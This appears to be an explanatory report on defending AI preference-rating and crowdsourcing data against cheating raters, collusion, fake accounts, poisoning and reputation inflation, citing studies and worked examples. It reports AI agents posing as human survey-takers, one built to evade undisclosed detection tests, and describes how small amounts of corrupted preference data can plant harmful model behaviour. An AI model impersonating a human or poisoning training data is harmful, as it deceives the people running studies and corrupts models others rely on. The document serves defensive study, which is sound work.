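In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the employer first give the items to a chatbot, then group them by the chatbot's answer and apply the correlated agreement rule within each group.

In the example above, a copier reports an error on every item where the chatbot reports one. Among those items, the copier matches a colleague as often on different items as on the same item, and so scores zero. Two careful raters still score about 0.06 points on them, because both tend to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

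The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, the public dataset that Huang and colleagues also used. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. With the new method, a randomly chosen honest rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% for plain agreement and 68% for the Dawid-Skene method. In the worst tenth of trials, both older methods fell below 50%, so they tended to rank cheats above honest raters.

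The method works less well if the rater uses a different chatbot from the employer. It also can't reliably catch someone who judges an item honestly and then blends in a chatbot's opinion. Some of the original human raters scored below the average cheater, possibly because they had harder items.

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to recognise AI judges by their preferences, such as for complex or confident answers. It needs only the ratings and the answers. Its F1 score combines the share of AI ratings it catches with the share of the ratings it flags that are from AI. For choices between two answers, F1 was 63.9% with one judgment and 85.0% with sixteen. The detector did worse when ratings came from a mixture of AI models or used a coarse scale. Models whose answers people liked better were also harder to detect, so detection will probably get harder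 as chatbots improve.

Even 85% isn't good enough to justify dismissing anyone, because it could describe a detector that catches 85% of cheats and wrongly flags 15% of honest raters. If 100 of 1,000 raters cheat, that detector flags 85 cheats and 135 honest raters.

### Picking easy items

Suppose a strong rater gets 95% of easy items and 75% of hard ones right, while a weak rater gets 90% and 60%. If the strong rater takes equal numbers of each and the weak rater takes only easy items, the strong rater scores 85% and the weak one 90%. A system that promotes people on raw accuracy would promote the weak rater over the strong one.

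Assigning tasks at random solves most of this, but only if raters can't avoid tasks by skipping them or letting them expire. Raters should still be able to skip some tasks, because someone who knows nothing about medicine ought to decline a question about doses. Instead of banning skips, the employer can compare each rater's accuracy with that of other raters on the same items. If these two raters are typical, the average is 92.5% on easy items and 67.5% on hard ones. The strong rater is then 5 points above average and the weak one 2.5 points below.

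Reviewers can also game the system by upholding every judgment without reading it. If 90% of the judgments they see are sound, they will be right 90% of the time. The employer should therefore score reviewers separately on sound judgments and planted mistakes, and keep planting mistakes after promotion.

### Behaving well until promoted

If a rater stops trying after promotion, a score that gives more weight to recent work will soon drop. A rater who stays careful on most items and cheats on only a few is harder to catch.

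Suppose a full rater judges 400 comparisons a week, 20 of which are audited. The rater is normally right 85% of the time but deliberately picks the worse answer on one topic, which makes up 5% of the work. Overall accuracy falls only to 81.5%. Distinguishing 81.5% from 85%, with a 5% risk of error each way, takes about 1,200 audited items, or more than a year of audits. Because detection is so unlikely, the honesty condition may fail even for a well-paid rater.

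Separating the audits by topic helps a lot. About one audited item a week falls on the chosen topic, and after five weeks the rater will probably have at most one of the five right. An honest rater with 85% accuracy would do that badly only about one time in 450. But a programme with 1,000 raters and 20 topics would still produce about 45 false alarms, so a bad result should lead to more checks before any penalty.

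### Sabotage by one person

A contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". This is one anonymous person's account, and nobody has published evidence of damage to a model.

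The contractor's doubt is reasonable when sabotage is spread thinly. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and honest raters pick A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 between the reward model's scores. If one person supplies 4% of the comparisons and always picks B, the gap shrinks to about 0.86. If that person picks at random, it shrinks to 0.95. The reward model still scores A higher in both cases.

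A rater who always picks the worse answer is also easy to detect, because they score far below the 50% on gold items that random guessing would get. Once the Dawid-Skene method has identified such a rater, it treats each of their votes as evidence for the other answer.

Sabotage is more dangerous when it is concentrated on one topic. If the saboteur supplies about a third of the comparisons on that topic, B comes out ahead. This could happen in a specialist subject or a rare language with few raters. A cap on one person's share of the data therefore has to apply to each topic as well as to the whole dataset. A 5% cap requires at least 20 raters per topic, and for some subjects an employer won't find that many.

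*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make one existing form of RLHF perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, the rater gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something that none of the raters cares about. The paper proposes estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median. If five raters' estimated weights on flattery are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0, the average is 1.16 but the median is 0.2, and the fifth rater gains nothing by exaggerating further.

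Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that without further assumptions, any method that gives raters no reason to lie can do very badly. With ten raters, it may deliver only a tenth of the benefit of the best possible model. The median method avoids this under extra assumptions, but it needs plenty of varied data from every rater.

The danger may be smaller in practice. In this model, a rater exaggerates by choosing one side more consistently than their true preferences would lead them to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters can misstate only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a rule under which raters gain nothing by lying. This offers little protection against the contractor who wanted to make the AI worse, since such a person isn't trying to get an AI they like.

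### What hidden tests and monitoring can catch

Hidden gold items are useful at every level, but they become less effective as raters see them repeatedly. If an employer has 200 and shows each rater 20 at random every week, a rater has seen about 65% of them after ten weeks. Ordinary comparisons seldom repeat, so a rater with a good memory can recognize repeated items as tests. Repeating some ordinary items makes the tests harder to spot and also measures consistency. The employer should retire old gold items and include some that popular chatbots get wrong but careful people get right. It will have to replace those whenever a better chatbot comes out.

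Speed is a poor sign of AI use. OpenAI's reviewers look out for people who finish very quickly, according to Cox. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Switching between browser tabs was also an unreliable sign, with many false alarms and many misses.

Copying and pasting was the best signal of AI use, but it works better for written answers than for ratings, because a rater can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot which answer is better and click the choice by hand. Blocking copy and paste did little good on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions, and some had apparently disabled the monitoring code.

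Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The request also kept some AI agents from completing the survey. In February 2026 the researchers asked Claude's browser agent to take that version of the survey 30 times, and it refused every time. Perplexity's agent completed it 7 times out of 30.

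Keeping tests secret matters more than which test is used. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues invited experts to build agents that could pass as human in a survey. The tests caught all six agents whose designers didn't know what was in the survey, but never caught the one whose designer did. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while people took about 8 minutes and were paid $1. Cheating on this survey was therefore unprofitable, but the agent cost only about $17 an hour to run, and some expert raters earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

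An employer can vary its tests and hold unannounced live audits. In an audit, a reviewer calls the rater, who shares their screen and judges a few new comparisons while explaining each choice. Xu and Malkin recommend screen recording only as a last resort because it invades privacy. A few short calls each year are easier to justify than constant surveillance, and they test whether the rater can do the work unaided.

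### False accusations

The more participants cheat, the more likely it is that someone who failed a test was cheating. If honest people fail the agent tests at the same 2.4% rate online as in person, and every agent fails, then nearly 40% of the Prolific participants who failed were honest, compared with under 4% on Mechanical Turk.

Repeated testing makes the problem worse. An honest rater with a 2.4% chance of failing each weekly test has a 47% chance of failing at least once in six months, if the failures are independent. They may not be independent, because if an unusual way of typing causes them, the same few people will fail repeatedly.

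Human reviewers also make mistakes. Two researchers read the responses in Xu and Malkin's survey and suspected six people whom the copy-paste records and self-reports had not flagged. They also accepted 11 people who had been flagged. Nobody knows who was right in each case, because the study had no independent proof of AI use. The researchers could not distinguish people who had a chatbot write an answer from people who only used it to correct their grammar. An employer that cares about the difference should say which tools it allows.

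This is why OpenAI's instruction to judge the overall pattern is sensible. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) also found that patterns across a person's full set of answers can reveal AI use. The rule against telling raters why they are under suspicion is harder to defend. It protects the tests, as the agent built with inside knowledge shows, but makes a fair appeal almost impossible.

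A supervised retest can settle many of these cases without revealing how the employer detects AI. The employer can use the 100-item gold test described earlier, with new items. That test separates strong raters from weak ones well and takes little more than a day for someone who judges 400 comparisons a week. It can't prove that a good rater never used AI, so the employer would still need to audit that person more often for a while.

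The employer should pay for the retest and the disputed work, so that it never profits from a false alarm. Xu and Malkin paid every participant, including those they suspected of using AI, though a company with thousands of raters might find that expensive.

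## Collusion and fake accounts

When several raters judge the same item, the others can usually outvote one dishonest person, but a group that votes together can decide the verdict. If the employer scores raters by how often they agree with the verdict, the group also raises its own scores. Its members may be friends or classmates, or one person may run all the accounts.

### Voting rings on Stack Overflow

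Stack Overflow doesn't publish its fraud investigations, so *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* draws on members' posts about fraud on two discussion sites. In March 2018 the researchers searched for "voting ring", got 8,551 posts and read a random sample of 1,697. Only 74 described a particular kind of fraud. The researchers sorted these into six types, and the last column of the table lists what each might look like among AI raters.

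| Type | On Stack Overflow | Among AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Voting ring | Members upvote each other's posts | Raters agree on their answers in advance |
| Bounty gaming | A member offers points for a good answer and gives them to a friend | A reviewer upholds a friend's judgments |
| Revenge voting | A member downvotes someone after a dispute | A reviewer overturns the work of a rater who once marked them down |
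| Badge hunting | A group downvotes a question, then upvotes an answer to it, to win a badge for rescuing bad questions | A group makes easy items look hard |
| Edit gaming | A member makes trivial edits for 2 points each | A rater submits trivial critiques |
| Closing ring | A group flags someone's posts for closure | A group reports a rater's work as faulty |

Voting rings came up most often, in 26 of the 74 posts. The search phrase probably explains part of this, so rings may not be the most common fraud. In a ring of four, an accepted answer with three upvotes earns its writer 45 points, more than 22 accepted edits would. One post described students at one university who had opened dozens of accounts. Some accounts asked poor questions, others answered with mostly plagiarised text, and the group then voted for its own posts.

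The researchers also looked for rings in the site's public records. They took the 21,072 members who had exchanged answers with another member, linked each pair, and divided the network into clusters with a standard algorithm. Their most accurate method flagged clusters that had no links to outsiders and at least eight answers between members, all posted within 24 hours of the question. It found 37 clusters with 111 members. Stack Overflow had cancelled votes for 73% of these members, compared with 7% of a sample whose reputation had risen faster than average. Methods that looked for near-identical questions or answers were less accurate, at 41% to 62%.

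These percentages measure agreement with the site's own corrections, which are imperfect evidence of fraud. A member can lose points because an innocent voter closed an account, and a correctly flagged ring that Stack Overflow never noticed would count as a false alarm. The site also deletes the records of people it bans, so the worst offenders may be missing from the data. Two colleagues who use the same software could easily answer each other's questions within a day without colluding.

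### One person, several votes

Methods for combining votes usually assume that different people cast them. Sybil accounts break that assumption because they let one person submit the same opinion or lie several times, so that it looks like agreement among several people.

Fake accounts can be cheap. Contributors to X's Community Notes must verify a phone number from a trusted carrier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by Stanford researchers and X staff, estimates that an account costs about $3 a month to keep and a rating costs about 5 cents. Ten accounts for a month and ten ratings would therefore cost about $30.50. In simulations on real data, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the publication threshold. That figure is for X's core formula alone, without its other safeguards.

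A stricter identity check makes accounts more expensive, but people can sell or rent an account after passing it, and the buyer is never checked. Levels add to the problem by making accounts worth more. In the earlier example, a level that paid an extra $50 a week had a future value of $450 to a rater who expected to stay. A rater who is about to leave loses nothing by selling the account, and the buyer gets the level without taking a test. A sudden change in a rater's device, working hours or accuracy is therefore a good reason for a supervised retest.

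### Who gets which item

An employer can weaken a group considerably by choosing who judges each item. Suppose 20% of a large pool of raters collude, and the employer draws five raters at random for each item. The chance that at least three of the five are colluders is

P(majority) = Σ C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5 − k), for k from 3 to 5

This comes to 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 5.8%. If raters can choose their own items, three accounts can win every item they pick, however large the pool.

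The group also wins some items without a majority, because honest raters make mistakes. In the table, honest raters are right 85% of the time and colluders always vote for the wrong answer.

| Share of raters who collude | Items where colluders hold a majority | Items with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 32.6% |

Small pools of raters are more vulnerable to collusion. If only ten people can judge answers in a rare language and three of them are friends, the friends will hold a majority on one item in 12. Letting raters skip items freely would undo random assignment here too.

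X lets contributors rate whatever notes they like, so it couldn't switch entirely to random assignment without losing ratings. Selvam and colleagues describe a compromise that X now uses, which is to calculate each note's score a second time using only ratings that X asked contributors for. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. An AI company already chooses which items each rater gets, so it can assign every item at random at little extra cost.

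### How a captured verdict changes the scores

Under consensus-based scoring, a group that controls the verdicts also gains reputation. A weak rater who is right 65% of the time, working with four honest raters who are right 85% of the time, agrees with the majority on about 68% of items. A strong rater working with four equally accurate raters would agree with the majority on about 86%.

Suppose the weak rater joins two others, and the three of them decide the verdict on 60% of the items they judge. They score 100% on those items and 68% on the rest, for an average of 87%. If colluders decide the verdict wrongly on one in ten of an honest rater's items, the honest rater's score falls from 86% to 79%. With a promotion threshold of 80%, the employer would promote the three colluders and reject the better rater.

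Once colluders are promoted, they can control later items more easily. In the design described earlier, a junior's vote counts for a quarter of a full rater's, so two colluders with full votes outweigh three honest juniors by 2 to 0.75. If 20% of the pool are colluders with full votes and everyone else is a junior, the colluders control at least the 26% of items that have two or more of them, up from 5.8%.

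Gold items and expert audits break this cycle because the correct answers come from outside the group. Any employer that uses consensus-based scoring should therefore require good results on gold items before promoting a rater.

### Simulated attacks on Community Notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how many dishonest raters it takes to defeat X's formula. Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters and ran X's public code on the simulated data. This was a very fair test of the formula, because the simulated raters and notes behaved exactly as it assumes. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern in X's data.

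Some raters, called "bad", rated poor notes honestly but reversed their usual behaviour on notes good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters always did this, without coordinating, X's formula published only unhelpful notes.

In another test, the bad raters attacked only notes from one side. Once they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every good note from that side and had almost no effect on the other side's notes. The share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

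X tries to stop this by removing raters who match the final verdict less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked well while bad raters were a small minority, but failed once they reached around 12%, when they had begun to determine the verdicts used to judge them. This is the same cycle as in the example of the three colluders.

The simulated bad raters had an unrealistic advantage because they knew exactly which notes deserved publication. The simulations also focus on the core formula and the filter, while X has other safeguards, such as software that looks for people who repeatedly rate together. But even when every rater was honest, the formula left 30% to 40% of good notes unpublished in the baseline case. That share fell to 1.3% when every rater judged every note, so much of the weakness comes from having too few ratings. The simulated notes averaged about 92 ratings each, and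 an AI company would normally buy far fewer.

Truong and colleagues suggest a different filter, which would look for raters who undervalue published notes. They did not test it, and it may have the same flaw, because once a group controls which notes are published, the filter would learn from the wrong ones. Their suggestion to watch for sudden changes seems more useful. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that X's formula published fell from about 20% to 1%. An AI company could flag any topic on which raters' preferences shift abruptly and send a sample of those items to experts.

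### Publishing by precedent

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes an additional way for notes to qualify. The rule compares a note with earlier ones on eight measures, including how much support and opposition came from each side. It publishes the note if the evidence is at least as strong on all eight as it was for five notes that X has already published, and if no rejected note had evidence as strong. The note must still pass after the software adds one imaginary opposing vote of the greatest possible weight.

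This last test guarantees that, as long as the estimates of the raters stay fixed, one more hostile rating can't undo the basic case for publication. An extra favourable rating also can't count against a note, though it sometimes does under X's formula. The guarantee doesn't cover larger groups, or people who change their ratings or build up a misleading record on other notes.

Laprevotte then simulated attacks on X's core formula, alone and combined with the new rule.

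| Attack by established accounts | X's core formula alone | With the new rule added |
|---|---|---|
| One account suppresses a published note | 24.4% of targets | 5.6% |
| Five accounts get a pending note published | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| Twenty accounts suppress a published note | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Twenty accounts get a pending note published | 66.5% | 69.3% |

The rule makes it harder for small groups to suppress notes and easier for them to promote notes, because it gives notes another route to publication. It makes almost no difference against 20 accounts. A further safety margin reduces the five-account figure from 17.7% to 11.9%, but it also cuts the number of extra notes published from 35,945 to 19,927.

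Employers who combine five votes can require four to agree instead of three. A group with 20% of the raters can then force a verdict on only 0.7% of items, but any two colluders can block a verdict, and at least two will be present on 26% of items. Blocked items need extra votes but don't add wrong labels, so the stricter rule is probably worth using for important questions.

### How much bad data it takes

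Wrong verdicts matter only if they change the model. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed a random share of the choices in Anthropic's public dataset and trained reward models on the result. It then measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Reversing about 16% of the choices halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters required about 33%.

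In the five-rater example, a group with 20% of the pool produced wrong verdicts on 19% of items. If Wu's results carry over, that would be enough to halve the smaller model's margin.

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the answer that people preferred. This check would probably miss collusion, since accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the choices were reversed. Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. The model trained with half of the choices reversed did no better than a random pick, although the scores it gave its selections kept rising.

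The effect of wrong choices on a model depends on which comparisons are wrong. When Wu reversed the closest 30% of comparisons, the small model changed its preference on 40% of pairs. Reversing the 30% with the clearest winners changed its preference on only 23%. Colluding raters are also hardest to tell from honest ones on close comparisons.

Planting a hidden, narrow effect can take much less corrupted data. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which corrupting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant harmful behaviour in a language model. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 500 comparisons, which one full-time rater can produce in a little over a week. Average quality scores are therefore a poor defence against targeted sabotage, which is another reason to cap each rater's share of the comparisons on each topic.

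One defence is to limit the influence of any small group of comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a simplified form of DPO, the training method that learns directly from comparisons. In this form, the effect of reversing a comparison depends only on how different the two answers are, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which choices are false. The developer assumes that at most K choices are false and drops the K comparisons that would do the most damage if reversed.

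Suppose the 100 most influential of 10,000 comparisons each have an impact of 1, and the rest each have an impact of 0.2. Reversing those 100 would shift the average training signal by at most 100/10,000, or 0.01. If the developer removes them, reversing 100 of the others would shift it by at most 20/9,900, or about 0.002.

However, the 100 dropped comparisons may all have been honest. Losing them could shift the signal by up to 0.012 according to Yang and colleagues' formula, more than the attack itself. The method helps when an attacker concentrates on influential comparisons and the dropped data resembles the rest. A gentler version keeps every comparison but gives the influential ones less weight.

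### Removing the reason to lie

Some raters would lie to get a model they prefer. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example showing that ordinary averaging is not strategyproof.

Rater 1 cares only about accuracy and Rater 2 only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and style B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. The developer picks the style with the higher total reported benefit. If both raters are honest, A wins 1 to 0.75. If Rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, their reported benefit from A drops to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A's total falls to 0.5, and B wins. Rater 1's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

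As mentioned earlier, preventing this completely can cost ten raters nine tenths of the possible benefit. For k raters, and benefits on a scale where the best possible model scores about 1, the theorem is that any strategyproof method has

worst-case loss ≥ (k − 1) / k

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. A voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater may leave the other nine with nothing they want, and the two fixed options may both be bad for everyone.

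The median method mentioned earlier avoids this by allowing a small reward for lying and making extra assumptions about the available models. If d is the number of qualities that raters care about and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Four times as many comparisons per rater halve it. The loss in accuracy is at most proportional to

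√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. With four times as many raters, each would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The theorem covers only a rater who changes their reports alone, so it doesn't protect against groups acting together. Using a median still limits how far a group can shift the result. If 20 of 100 raters all report the same extreme value, the median moves from the honest raters' 50th percentile to about their 63rd. A group with more than half of the raters controls the median completely.

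Another approach is to pay people to tell the truth, but *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that earlier payment schemes handled feedback from a single worker. It calls it "highly challenging" to get honest reports from several strategic workers while still learning to combine them well.

### Finding groups and hiding verdicts

An employer can draw a collusion graph, in which a line joins each pair of raters who agree suspiciously often. Shared mistakes are better evidence of collusion than shared correct answers, since two careful raters will often both be right.

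Suppose 1,000 raters all judge the same 100 gold items, each with two possible answers, and each rater is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, two raters will make the same mistake on about two items. About one pair in 11,000 would share ten or more mistakes by chance, so treating that many as a sign of collusion would wrongly implicate about 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs. The number would be higher in practice, because some items mislead many people in the same way. Raters who copy the same chatbot would also appear to be colluding, although they may never have met.

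This evidence accumulates slowly during ordinary work. If each rater judges 400 comparisons a week and the employer randomly assigns five raters to each comparison, any two raters share fewer than two items a week. Random assignment therefore makes collusion harder both to carry out and to detect. When a pair looks suspicious, the employer can give both people the same gold items for a while without telling them.

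Asking suspects to explain their past choices is unlikely to show whether they voted honestly. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers. On some trials, Wu asked them to justify their choice but showed them the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. If people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a vote was honest.

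A safer response to a suspicious cluster of accounts is to recalculate the verdicts without its votes. X does this with Community Notes to look for notes whose scores change a lot. An AI company could send the affected items to new raters and wait for stronger evidence before demoting anyone.

Hiding votes and verdicts makes it harder for colluding raters to trust each other. If someone pays five raters to favour an answer but can't see their votes, the raters may take the money and vote honestly. Raters who can't see verdicts also can't learn which false answers succeed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their votes, which is a reason to keep some details private. Colluding raters can still get around this secrecy to some extent by sending each other photographs of their screens.

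It also deprives honest raters of feedback. As with demotions, the employer can explain results on gold items it is about to retire, and it can release other verdicts in batches a few weeks later. Delay alone would do less against outsiders who don't need quick results, such as a patient attacker on X, which publishes its ratings after 48 hours.

### Checking who is behind an account

Contracting firms' identity checks can be intrusive. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a dispute over Outlier, Scale AI's platform for recruiting raters. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the EU's data protection law. noyb alleges that workers face repeated identity checks involving official documents and video of their faces, and that trackers linked to companies such as TikTok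 and Facebook collect data while they use the site. It also says that four workers asked for their personal data and got no answer.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said it discloses its practices and workers agree to them, and that checks and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure correct payment. It also said it doesn't sell workers' data. No regulator has found that Scale broke the law.

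Outlier's own documents, which Popular AI also examined, describe some of the practices. The privacy policy allows Scale to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker last uses the platform. On some projects, software captures the worker's screen about once a minute. Workers can refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases this can happen after a single capture.

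Repeated face checks make it harder to sell an account, unlike a single document check at entry, but the original owner could pass the check and then let someone else do the work. Neither check will stop real people from agreeing on their votes in a group chat. Advertising trackers have no obvious use against fake accounts, account sales or collusion, so an employer could drop them without weakening its defences.

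A more proportionate system would check identity when a rater joins, when they gain power over other people's work, and when the account's behaviour changes sharply. An outside verifier could hold the documents, as in Friedman and Resnick's proposal for certified pseudonyms. The employer would still need raters' names to pay them, but it wouldn't have to store images of their faces.

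## Why reputation scores inflate and how to keep them informative

Reputation scores can become less useful even when nobody cheats, because they can rise without a matching rise in quality. The best evidence for this reputation inflation comes from online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers after each deal. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings had become much more positive in five marketplaces. In the one studied most closely, much of the rise came from buyers lowering their standards.

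A draft of that article, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), describes the five marketplaces. Two are labour markets where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and design. The other three are for renting homes, renting durable items for a short time, and ordering local services. All five prevent people from retaliating against a bad rating with one of their own, so fear of retaliation can't explain the rise in ratings.

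### Why unhappy customers give good ratings

Suppose a freelancer does poor work. A low rating would warn other employers, but it could also make it harder for the freelancer to get future jobs. The employer may feel guilty about that, or expect an angry message, and so gives four stars. Once enough employers do this, four stars no longer indicates good work. Other employers start to avoid freelancers with four stars, so a four-star rating now hurts the freelancer, and the next mildly disappointed employer gives five.

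Filippas and colleagues describe the employer's choice with a simple condition. An employer who got bad work reports it honestly if

b > c × Δw

Here b is the satisfaction of telling the truth, Δw is the pay that a bad rating costs the freelancer, and c is the share of that loss the employer feels.

The size of Δw, the pay a freelancer loses from a bad rating, depends on how other employers rate. In one illustration, half of the freelancers succeed on 80% of jobs and the rest on 20%. If all employers rate honestly, a freelancer with a good rating has a 68% chance of doing the next job well, and one with a bad rating has a 32% chance. Employers pay according to these chances, so a bad rating lowers pay by 0.36 of the value of a successful job. If nearly all employers give good ratings regardless of performance, a good rating implies only a 50% chance, and the loss from a bad rating falls to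 0.18.

In this model, a bad rating does less harm as lying becomes more common. Because the model has only two possible ratings, it can explain why people hide bad experiences but not how four stars changes from a good rating to a bad one. The argument for that change depends on the data.

### Higher satisfaction or lower standards

Most of the data come from one of the labour markets. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) reports that the average rating there rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.79 in May 2016. The share of perfect ratings rose from 32% to 85%.

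Ratings would also rise if freelancers improved or the site made better matches. To separate real improvement from inflation, the researchers trained a program to predict star ratings from the comments employers wrote with them. They trained it on early comments and then ran it on later ones, so its predictions reflected the early standard. If employers had simply become happier, the predictions should have risen as fast as the real ratings.

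In one version of the test, the actual average rating rose from 3.75 to 4.84 stars, while the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.45. The comments therefore don't account for 0.39 of the 1.09-star rise, or 36%. This estimate varies a good deal between versions of the study.

| Version | Evidence | Share of the rise due to lower standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 working paper | Comments, with a program trained on the earliest quarter | 36% |
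| 2017 working paper | Comments, with a program trained on two quarters of 2008 | 48% |
| 2017 working paper | Nearly identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 | About 30% of the rise between those years |
| 2020 draft | Comments, with a revised analysis | 67.7% |
| 2022 article | Its overall conclusion | "Much" of the rise |

Filippas and colleagues treat their estimates as minimums, because praise in comments may have inflated too. But the method can also overestimate inflation. A comment such as "thank you" can reflect many levels of satisfaction, and a program trained when ratings averaged four stars will tend to predict four stars for it. If later employers who wrote "thank you" really were happier, the method would attribute some of their higher ratings to lower standards. This is harder to believe for employers who called the work "terrible", whose average rating rose from 1.4 stars in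 2008 to 2.4 in 2015.

Private ratings are better evidence that standards fell. From April 2013 the site also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised to keep the answers private. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Filippas and colleagues compared both kinds of rating for the same jobs over nine months in 2014 and 2015, and found that the public ratings rose slightly while the private ones fell.

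### When the private ratings became public

In March 2015 the site began showing each freelancer's average private rating on their profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't work out who had given which rating. Private ratings started rising straight away.

In the 2017 paper, Filippas and colleagues reported that ratings rose by 0.24 points on the ten-point scale. The rise predicted from the comments was 0.12 points, which leaves lower standards to explain the other half. The 2020 draft reports a more careful analysis, comparing each employer's ratings before and after the change. The gap between real and predicted ratings widened by about 0.07 points immediately and by another 0.01 each month. These effects are small, and the whole site changed at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, but their direction matches what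 the theory predicts.

The anonymity should have protected employers from retaliation, so Filippas and colleagues think that many employers didn't want to hurt the freelancer. They also suggest that freelancers may have started telling employers how much the private rating now mattered.

### What a pass is worth when nearly everyone passes

Inflation can leave an employer with a threshold that almost everyone meets, like the 95% approval rate on Mechanical Turk. Suppose 98% of raters pass. By Bayes' rule,

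P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) / P(pass) ≤ P(good) / 0.98

If about 98% of raters pass a test, passing raises the probability that a rater is good by at most about 2% in relative terms, because a good rater's chance of passing can't exceed 1. If half of all raters are good, at most about 51% of those who pass are good, even if everyone who failed was bad. To raise the share of good raters from 50% to 90%, a test has to reject at least 44% of the pool.

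High average ratings can still be useful if good and bad people get low ratings at different rates. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time.

For example, if good sellers get a bad rating on 1% of sales and poor sellers on 10%, then about 78% of good sellers have a spotless record after 25 sales, compared with 7% of poor ones. Nearly 95% of all ratings are positive, but a spotless record still helps distinguish good sellers from poor ones. An employer should therefore worry less about the average score than about whether good and bad raters still get different scores.

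On the labour market, ratings increasingly failed to distinguish between freelancers. In the 2017 paper, differences between freelancers explained 68% of the variation in ratings at the start of the data and only 30% by 2016. The researchers interpreted this as a loss of information, assuming that freelancers' abilities had stayed equally spread out. If the weakest freelancers had left, the explained share would have fallen even if all the ratings were honest.

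### Points that pile up and rules that change

Scores can also rise when voters' standards stay the same. On Stack Overflow, a useful answer from 2010 can still collect upvotes today. Ten answers that each get one upvote a month together earn 100 points a month. After 20 months, their author has the 2,000 points needed to edit other people's posts, without writing anything new or showing that their knowledge is current.

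A total score also rewards volume. If an employer gave raters one point for each correct judgment, a rater who judged 600 comparisons a week and got 65% right would earn 390 points, while one who judged 400 and got 85% right would earn only 340.

A rule change can raise scores overnight. In 2019 Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* announced that each question upvote would be worth 10 points instead of 5, including all past votes. The company expected about 2.4 million people to gain reputation, and some of them gained new privileges. A member with 150 upvotes on questions and 100 on answers went from 1,750 points to 2,500, enough to edit other people's posts directly.

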